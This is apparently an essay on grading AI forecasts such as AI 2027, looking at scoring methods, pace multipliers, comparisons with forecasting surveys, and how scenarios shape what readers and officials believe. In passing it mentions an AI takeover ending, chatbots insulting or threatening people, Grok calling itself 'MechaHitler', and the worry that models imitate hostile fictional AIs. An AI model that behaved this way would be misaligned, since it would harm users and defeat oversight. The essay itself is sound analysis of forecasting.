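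Multiplying the two scores encourages anyone who wants a high score to fill a scenario with long shots. A wrong claim gets zero however bold it was, while a right one gets up to ten points. A claim that nobody else expects and that has a 50% chance of being right therefore averages five points, compared with four for repeating the expert consensus and being right every time. Hindsight may also have biased the difficulty ratings, because the evaluator assigned them in 2025, when chatbots no longer seemed surprising.

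He spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. To assess the prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations, he cited a Chinese model that had used less than a tenth of that. A reader pointed him to Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10^25 and supports the prediction much better. Another of his verdicts looks doubtful because he counted the prediction that 2024 would bring nothing substantially bigger than the models of 2023 among Kokotajlo's most impressive. When Collier went through the story with Kokotajlo a year later, she counted it as a miss because some companies had trained bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed.

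In the story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build many new factories. The evaluation found that seven opened between 2022 and 2024, of which three could make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies could build them. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to forget how slow the physical world is. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also predicted no self-driving cars and no boost to economic growth by 2026, and that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

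The claim about propaganda is hard to grade because, as Kokotajlo pointed out, the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. A grader who can only mark claims right or wrong will probably mark such a claim wrong because nobody has seen the effect. That would be a mistake if people would try to hide the effect.

### Measuring speed

Grading claims one by one has another weakness: something that happens six months late counts the same as something that never happens. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, wanted to know how fast reality was moving compared with their scenario. For each quantity they could check, they estimated a pace-of-progress multiplier:

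multiplier = speed of real progress / speed the scenario predicted

A pace of 1 means events are on the scenario's schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means they take twice as long as in the scenario to reach the same point. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65.

AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and has AI go from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That year starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those intervals become about 32 months (21/0.65) and 51 months (33/0.65), which moves the period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

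| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | A typical model run with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
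| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Already noticeable in early 2025, then rising | Far behind |

The results are very uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, AI started at 72% and gained only 2.5 of the 13 points it was forecast to gain by mid-2025. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. The AI Futures Project was very uncertain about the size of the largest training run, since companies rarely disclose such figures. Its best guess was that nobody had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

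The result for time horizons depends on what counts as the prediction. The multiplier is 1.04, but it drops to 0.66 if progress is compared with the faulty curve in AI 2027's published graph. Most readers had seen only that curve, so it was as fair for them to say that horizons were behind schedule as it was for the modellers to say they were on schedule.

### One number from fifteen

Combining such different results requires deciding how to weight them. Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave an overall figure between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

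For example, suppose all seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, and the other eight, two in each of four other categories, are at half pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. This is a good reason, and their choice lowered the scenario's score, so they were hardly flattering themselves. But they had also lengthened their timelines during 2025, and a lower multiplier fitted their newer view. To avoid suspicion of bias, a reader has to choose the weights before seeing the results.

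A July 2026 note on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post says that newer data point to about 75%, up from their original figure. The following month, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase reflects faster growth, especially in revenue, but the team had also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 computing power predictions, which had mostly been on pace. Removing old deadlines makes sense for measuring current speed, but it means that a rise from 65% to 80% doesn't by itself show that progress sped up.

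Individual measures moved even more. In February, the leading company's valuation was growing at 44% of the predicted pace. A few months later, Lifland told readers of the blog Second Thoughts that it was about on trend, based on private trading prices. It was still behind by official valuations. The scenario predicted $1 trillion in April 2026, when OpenAI's official valuation was about $850 billion.

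Kokotajlo also uses the multiplier as a forecasting method. In August he calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%. He was encouraged that these dates were close to his model's, and moved his forecast one month earlier as a result. However, the model extrapolates time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and the multiplier is calculated from the same kinds of measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

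### Seventeen per cent of what?

The most confusing result in the February grading concerns how much AI speeds up software research, which arguably matters most to AI 2027's plot. The spreadsheet gave it a multiplier of 17%. Second Thoughts reported this as a speedup only 17% as large as predicted, and argued that the overall 65% mostly reflected less important things, such as benchmark scores and data centres.

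Both authors replied that this was a misreading. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, but the grading still used the original starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario has AI making research 1.2 times faster at the start of the period and 1.5 times faster at the end. In reality, AI gives no speed-up at the start and makes research 1.25 times faster at the end. The real gain of 0.25 is about 83% of the predicted 0.3. But measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, the gain is only 0.05, or about 17% of the prediction.

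Even the authors described the figure in different ways. Kokotajlo said the slope was about as expected but the whole line was lower, and warned against concluding that progress was only 17% as fast. Lifland said the pace was "17% slower", which would ordinarily mean a multiplier of 83%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* accepts that pace is a poor way to describe this measure. If a scenario was already wrong about the present when it was written, a grader should report that error separately from the speed of later progress.

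The result also didn't last. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Their measure includes more than software, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the part of the scenario that had seemed furthest behind now seemed to be ahead. Readers couldn't have told from the average multiplier of 65% that this could happen within nine months.

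### Events that have no speed

A multiplier makes sense only if events follow the same course as the scenario at a different speed. AI 2027 puts its leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real lead was between zero and two months. A multiplier can't express that difference, which could change what happens later because a company with a small lead has less time to spend on safety.

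The scenario also has China merging its AI companies' research and concentrating their computing power by mid-2026. In the August update, the team wrote that this had apparently not happened. It could be late, in which case a multiplier would eventually reflect the delay, or Beijing might never do it.

For developments of this sort, the authors reviewed AI 2027 passage by passage and found most of it on track. Some of the successes took little foresight. They admitted that a long description of how companies train chatbots to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. Other successes depended on a generous reading. In the scenario, coding agents take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors did not see especially heavy use of those programs, but thought the "spirit of the prediction" was correct because people were letting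 agents work more independently.

They were less sure about a prediction that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted or threatened people without encouragement. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Some of this behaviour was prompted by users and some was spontaneous, so the authors left the verdict open. An outside grader might well have marked the prediction wrong.

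Authors who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, which helps them interpret vague sentences but also lets them choose a favorable reading. Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced this risk by publishing every quantitative prediction and its result. They could not do the same for the qualitative predictions, because a sentence such as "agents are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice" has no threshold to check.

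### The wording of a verdict

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids some of these problems by making about ten short predictions a year, each with a deadline roughly twelve months away. It never edits the wording afterwards, and it publishes a reason for every verdict. By its own grading, 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half a hit.

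Even this grading requires judgement. The State of AI Report counted two hits and five partial results for 2025, and giving half a point for each partial result raises that year's score from 20% to 45%. One of the hits was a prediction that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. The report counted it because the model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard, but noted that this was a lead on only one kind of task. A stricter grader could have called it partial.

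The strict deadline also penalises predictions that come true late. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A pace-of-progress multiplier would have counted the prediction as correct but running at a quarter of the expected speed. The miss is the right verdict for an investor with a one-year horizon, but the three-year delay would matter much less to a government deciding where to build chip factories.

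The paper rejects a coin flip as the standard of comparison because most of its predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. For events with a 10% chance, 48% would indeed be excellent. But the paper doesn't give the probability assigned to each event, so nobody can tell whether 48% means the predictions were too bold or too cautious.

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that open-source AI would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. The second claim is hard to grade because it can be read in two ways. By mid-2026 the best open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones, so the claim was right if it meant only that the very best models would stay closed, but wrong if it meant that secrecy would give the United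 States a lasting advantage. Graders should use the broader meaning because the essay's advice to lock down AI companies depends on it. Critics and defenders who pick whichever reading suits their case learn little about that advice.

The numbers in the essay were easier to check. Nathan Delisle audited them after a year and found that computing power had grown and algorithms had improved roughly as predicted, although individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the trend. The essay's largest claims, about an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 and an American government project to build AGI, can't be checked yet because their dates are still in the future.

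### Compared with whom?

A forecast's score means little without other people's forecasts on the same questions to compare it with. For 2025, a survey of AI progress described in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) provides that comparison. 421 people answered it between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI later compared their answers with what happened.

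| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
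| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, but were much worse at predicting revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI suspects this is because they had better data to extrapolate from for the benchmarks. Some forecasters gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench but only 58% of the time for revenue. Everybody was forecasting the same outcome, so one surprise made many people wrong at once. The 58% is therefore weak evidence that any particular person is overconfident.

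Three questions with stated probabilities also had clear answers. The median forecast was 60% that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to separate skill from luck.

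The timing of a forecast can affect its score as much as the forecaster's skill. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the highest known score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. People who answered earlier guessed too low, and later respondents guessed somewhat too high. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall, but eighth among the 138 who answered before the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project. Two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th. Lifland took part anonymously because he was in charge of deciding the outcomes and choosing the scoring method.

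These results show that several members of the AI 2027 team forecast the next year better than most people who follow AI closely. The scenario itself might have ranked differently, because its figures are for different dates and its authors had a few more months of news.

When there is no competing forecast, a scenario can be compared with a simple rule. Predicting no change on SWE-bench Verified from its starting point of 72% would have missed the mid-2025 result by 2.5 percentage points, while AI 2027 missed it by 10.5. The same rule fails badly on revenue, since OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to about $20 billion a year later. But assuming that revenue would triple, as many of the survey's respondents did, gives $16.5 billion, which isn't much worse than the scenario's $18 billion. On these two measures at least, months of work on the scenario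 added little accuracy over simple rules.

Forecasters find it surprisingly hard to beat simple rules such as assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. On the 38 questions with known answers, the typical individual did no better than either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than the typical individual, but still showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

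On AI, though, the tournament's participants were much too cautious. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. Todd, reviewing the 18 months to October 2026, also found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts did somewhat better, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. AI 2027 projected that its leading company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

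That ranking has a weakness, because Todd judges AI 2027 largely by its authors' own estimate that progress ran at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, but judges the other forecasters by how far they missed particular numbers. Still, the errors ran in different directions. AI 2027 was mostly too fast, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, while Todd was too slow. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026, so he expected the remaining progress to take several times as long as it did. In this period, it would have been wrong to assume that a bold scenario must be further from the truth than a moderate forecast.

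### From early accuracy to the later steps

One reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 combines two stories. In the first, AI keeps improving much as it has been, and in the second, it suddenly takes over most office work from early 2027. Every grading so far covers only the first story, which a forecaster can get right by extending trends. The second depends on whether automated research leads to a rapid takeoff and on how governments respond.

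Early accuracy appears to be a poor guide to a scenario's later steps, because people with different views about the long run have forecast the short run about equally well. In the survey for 2025, those who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks.

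According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who thinks AGI may be decades away, disagree less about next year's benchmark scores than about what those scores mean. Erdil could therefore predict every score correctly and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, or the reverse.

Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 story deserved some credit because it had correctly predicted the steps from text predictors to chatbots, to models that reason in writing, and then to agents, and roughly when each would come. He also pointed out that AI 2027 covers fewer years but more such steps, including models that keep learning after training and entirely new designs, which probably makes it harder to get right.

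Selection makes this record somewhat weaker evidence of skill. Suppose 20 people had each written a story in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Readers who went back only to the best story would probably find an impressive record even if nobody had any skill. This matters less for Kokotajlo because he has since done well in a forecasting survey that ranked everyone who took part.

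A forecast's subject may predict its reliability better than its author does. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the technical predictions in the 2021 story held up and most of the political and cultural ones did not. The evaluator who spent an hour on the story had the same impression. In the State of AI Report's record up to 2024, counting half points, predictions about products and companies scored 75% and those about geopolitics scored 38%, though there were only four about geopolitics. AI 2027's endings depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing, so Nardo expects the good technical record to be of limited help in judging them.

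By August, AI was reaching Cotra's milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't automatically raise her probability that AI research would soon run without humans, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

AI 2027 can soon be graded again, this time on its figures for the end of 2026. They include annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company, a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI that makes software research 1.9 times faster. Anthropic has already passed the revenue figure. In a typical run of the original model, AI also reaches a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success by then. The AI Futures Project wrote in February that even with all of these results, it would probably be hard to say with much confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

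## What scenarios tell readers and how they mislead them

Few people who encountered AI 2027 will read an assessment of its accuracy. Most read the story or a headline about it, and what they learned depended on how its authors and the press presented the scenario.

Writing a scenario forces the author to be specific, which also helps readers find mistakes. Lifland complains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. If a forecaster says only "30% by 2030", readers can't tell whether the forecaster is wrong about what happens before then. Someone writing a takeover scenario has to say what the AI does, who finds out and why nobody stops it.

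Critics can then name the step they reject. In a New York Times column reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kevin Roose agreed that powerful AI was coming soon but doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. The forecasters can answer that objection. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Roose that the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence", which gives them no specific step to defend. He may still be right, because a reader doesn't have to find the weakest step to doubt that anybody could forecast so many.

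A story can also show how hard it is to reach a good outcome. Lifland's team tried for a while to write a slowdown ending in which humans had much more than two or three months to make AI safe. They gave up because they could not make the international politics believable. A forecaster who only gave a probability of success might never have noticed this difficulty.

Scenarios can also reach people who would not follow a more technical forecast. One participant in an online discussion of AI forecasts said that explaining a probability distribution to his friends would take an hour and a large napkin, but that they could follow a story. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended AI 2027 because such work helps people notice important questions, although "nobody has a crystal ball". Lifland thinks that people who came to AI safety through the scenario probably understand the danger more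 clearly than those who came to it in other ways.

### How 2027 got into the title

When Lifland began the first draft in January 2024, his median forecast for AGI was 2038 and Kokotajlo's was 2027. The AI Futures Project has since published a history of both forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
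| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2028 two months before publication. Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

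A careful reader could therefore learn on the day of publication that the year in the title was not the authors' median forecast. But Kokotajlo told Roose, for a column published that week, that AI would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". A newspaper reader could reasonably conclude from this that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the top of the scenario on November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication. The note makes the same point as Alexander's post, that 2027 was their most likely year and not their median.

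The note did not prevent further confusion. When the team released its new model at the end of December, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its date for the end of the world. Inc ran a headline saying that an expert predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, although even in the scenario's worse ending people survive until 2030. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that also named the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror. Some articles had implied that the team was once confident of 2027, some had compared the old most likely year with a new median, and some had attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when it came from Lifland's settings.

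The second of these errors made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a shift of about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Measuring from 2027, the year in the title, adds another year. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

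The reports also went out of date quickly. The team moved its forecasts to earlier dates in April 2026 and again in November. Someone who had read only the January headlines would have thought the forecasts were still moving later.

### Whether the most likely year was a fair choice

One critic found the choice of 2027 slightly disingenuous because the forecasters' medians were 2028 and 2031, which made 2029 or 2030 the natural setting for the story. The critic argued that if 2027 passed without the events described, the public would dismiss the forecasters and miss the point of the warning.

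A co-author replied that authors can reasonably write about any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of their forecasts, if they say so openly. The team wanted the story to express one person's view because it expected a compromise among several people to work worse. The co-author later conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's and his own.

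Another participant compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone who adds up the steps of a job might get four months but tell a client six, because something usually goes wrong. A scenario also leaves out such delays. This is a good explanation of how honest forecasters end up with a fast scenario, but it also means that they would not plan around its date themselves.

The co-author's rule justifies the story better than it justifies the title, because the rule requires openness and people repeat a title without its footnotes. A later year might not have helped much, since many readers would also have taken "AI 2031" for a confident prediction. Still, if a disaster has a one-in-five chance of happening by a certain date, people have reason to hear about that date, even though the disaster probably won't have happened by then.

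### Why added detail persuades

Adding a detail to a prediction can only make it less likely, but it often makes it more believable. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about possible events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although any flood in California is also a flood in North America.

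Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people. Most were analysts, and many used scenarios. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47%, more than three times as much, to both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break.

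No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a route they had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and the story helped them. But the group that read about Poland also had to allow for the chance that Russia would not invade. The experiment shows that at least one of the two averages was wrong, but not which one. Similarly, a reader whose probability rises after finishing AI 2027 can't tell from the change alone whether the earlier or the later estimate was wrong.

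Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a meek importer under police investigation and asked two groups of students to rank several possible findings by likelihood. One group's list included "killed one of his employees." The other group's list added a motive, to keep the employee from talking to the police, and that group ranked the killing as more likely, on average. AI 2027 supplies many such motives. For instance, China steals the American model because China has fallen behind. The motive makes the theft easier to believe, but a theft for that reason is less likely than a theft for any reason.

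Readers may come to think an event more likely just by imagining it, even without reasons to expect it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not change their predictions of the team's record. A vivid scenario may therefore persuade readers even if the argument behind it is weak.

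Reading several scenarios may not solve this problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports an experiment in which experts imagined many ways Canada might break up and many futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, according to Econlib (2006), the average total for Canada was 158%, and the experts had raised their estimates for events that never happened.

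The scenario exercise most reduced the accuracy of people who were otherwise the best forecasters. Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas foxes, and those who rely on one big theory hedgehogs. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs scoffed at scenarios that did not fit their theory and stayed as accurate as before, while foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate. Econlib adds that accuracy fell most among foxes who specialised in the country concerned.

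An expert can rescale her probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If she gives one outcome 40% and the total is 158%, its rescaled probability is 40/158, or about 25%. But rescaling assumes that the exercise inflated every outcome in the same proportion. If one story was much more vivid than the others, its probability will still be too high after rescaling.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

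### What stories about AI change in readers

These older experiments measured probability judgments, while newer ones mostly measure concern and support for policies. The newer experiments show smaller effects than either the hopes or the fears about AI 2027 would suggest.

Giving an earlier date in a forecast seems to have little effect on readers. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs from software engineering to nursing by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read nothing about dates. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the groups given earlier dates were generally no more worried about losing jobs and no more supportive of a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Reading any of the three texts raised concern about unemployment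 but did not change people's views on policy. If this holds for longer texts, moving AI 2027 to 2030 would hardly have made it less persuasive.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about risks such as deepfakes and harmful chatbots. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. All of them raised concern, but the versions with a victim raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

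Readers can also help write scenarios. In two experiments, *The As-If Machine* (2026) compared an expert's short story with scenarios that people wrote with an AI about their own future. The personal scenarios made distant policy risks feel closer, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Specific details helped people picture the scenarios, but also gave them something to dispute. The paper suggests that making a subject feel closer changes attitudes most when people do not yet have firm views on it.

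A scenario can move readers without changing what they support or do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters to American parents, written as if from 2050, about life under climate change. The letters increased the parents' empathy with people in 2050 but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on donations.

A true story may be more persuasive. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) first tried to persuade Americans of catastrophic AI risks by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The quotes persuaded liberals fairly well but hardly persuaded conservatives. Replacing them with a simple account of a real event, the Hugging Face incident, made the message much more persuasive. Since this removed the executives and added the incident at the same time, either change could explain the result.

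Neuroscience News describes three experiments, with 10,800 participants, on how people respond to stories about existential risk from AI. The stories made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms that AI already causes, such as bias. The experiments tested a fear that critics of AI 2027 sometimes have, that doomsday stories distract people from present harms.

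All of these studies tested short texts on survey participants. AI 2027's readers chose to read something long, and some of them make policy or build AI. The studies are therefore better evidence of how a newspaper summary affects the public than of how the full scenario affects an official.

### The worst case that became business as usual

Climate science has a longer history of readers mistaking one scenario for the forecast. RCP8.5 is a worst-case pathway for greenhouse gas emissions in which the world expands its use of fossil fuels, especially coal, throughout the century. The climate scientists Zeke Hausfather, Glen Peters and Piers Forster wrote in a passage quoted by Eos that it "was never a likely outcome", even without climate policy.

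Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as where the world was heading. *On The Death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather et al.) partly blames poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Other pathways without climate policy were just as plausible, and some had far lower emissions, but RCP8.5 was called "business as usual". *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two senior American scientists who in 2021 still called that description "100% accurate".

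In April 2026 an international group published the scenarios for the next generation of climate models. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* reports that the highest now reaches 3.3°C of warming by 2100, down from 4.6°C to 4.9°C in the three previous rounds. The European Commission (2026) attributes the change to climate policy and cleaner technology and denies that the science was mistaken. Critics say RCP8.5 was never plausible. Hausfather and his co-authors think both views are partly right.

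By then politicians were using the misreading to attack climate researchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a Trump administration report that accuses researchers of creating a "bias towards alarm" by using RCP8.5 as the default future. Carbon Brief's *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* describes an executive order that quoted scientists' own warnings against calling RCP8.5 likely. The criticism of the label was correct, which made it useful to people who wanted to dismiss the rest of climate science too.

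Unlike RCP8.5, AI 2027 did present its scenario as a best guess, so a reader who takes it for a prediction is much closer to what was intended than someone who treated RCP8.5 as one. In both cases, though, a qualification the authors knew about disappeared as the work passed from one audience to another. This happened to RCP8.5 even though it was published as one of four pathways. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, people who oppose any regulation of AI will be able to say the forecast failed, whatever the authors' medians were.

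### The vice president's reading

The reaction to AI 2027 was bigger than Lifland expected, around the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. He remembers it as mostly positive, and says some people who disagreed with the scenario still found parts of it valuable. The team had sent the full draft and its supporting research to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, but he remained unconvinced.

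Roose warned that measured scenarios can drift into apocalyptic fantasy, and that writers who need drama may overlook duller outcomes, such as AI that mostly works as intended. He still thought the exercise was worth doing.

SE Gyges also argued that, whatever its authors intended, people took the scenario as a warning about losing to China, not about unsafe AI. Gyges cited an interview in which JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

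One reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same answer, reasoning that Washington has treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so a vice president who does not dismiss a pause outright has moved some way from that position. Both interpretations attribute more influence to AI 2027 than the interview supports. Vance could have held the same view of China before he read it, and Douthat, not Vance, raised the idea of a pause.

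The interview shows that a reader can accept most of a story and reject its lesson. Someone who finds the race with China convincing but the AI takeover far-fetched will conclude that the United States should race harder.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

If enough officials reached that conclusion, the scenario would help cause the race it describes. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. A forecast of rapid progress attracts money and talented people, which speeds up progress, and a pessimistic forecast can discourage investment.

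Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, is an example of a forecast that helped fulfil itself. The chip industry adopted it as a schedule, and companies knew they would lose customers if they fell behind. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It worked because everyone in the industry wanted the predicted result and could contribute to it. AI companies also want more capable AI, so forecasts of capability could fulfil themselves too. Nobody wants the ending in which AI kills almost everyone, but rivals who each fear losing could still create the race that leads to it.

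A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that AI 2027 is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they hope it does not come true. If governments read it, slow AI development and avoid a disaster, the scenario will look like a false alarm. The high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 is a partial example, since climate policy is one reason its emissions now look implausible.

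Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 50% chance if governments race and a 10% chance if they cooperate. She thinks there is an 80% chance they will race, so her overall probability of disaster is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If publishing this forecast lowers the chance of a race to 60%, the probability of disaster falls to 34%. If it instead frightens governments and raises that chance to 90%, the probability rises to 46%. In either case, publishing the forecast made the 42% figure wrong.

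The 50% and the 10% stay the same throughout, because each is conditional on what governments do. She should therefore publish both alongside the 42%. Critics could then dispute separately whether racing is dangerous and whether her warning makes racing more likely.

A related worry is that language models, which learn from internet text that includes stories about AIs turning against people, might learn to behave like the AIs in those stories. The AI Futures Project said in the title of a July 2025 post that it was not worried about this. This concern is separate from the effect on governments, so reassurance about one does not apply to the other.

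### Keeping the uncertainty attached

AI 2027 contained most of the warnings that its readers missed, but they were in footnotes, expandable boxes and a companion blog post. Authors can make the uncertainty easier to see, and could start by putting three dates from the forecast distribution in the subtitle. For example, Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for AI that matches top experts could be written as "10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050". A journalist who copied that line would have trouble turning it into a prediction for one year.

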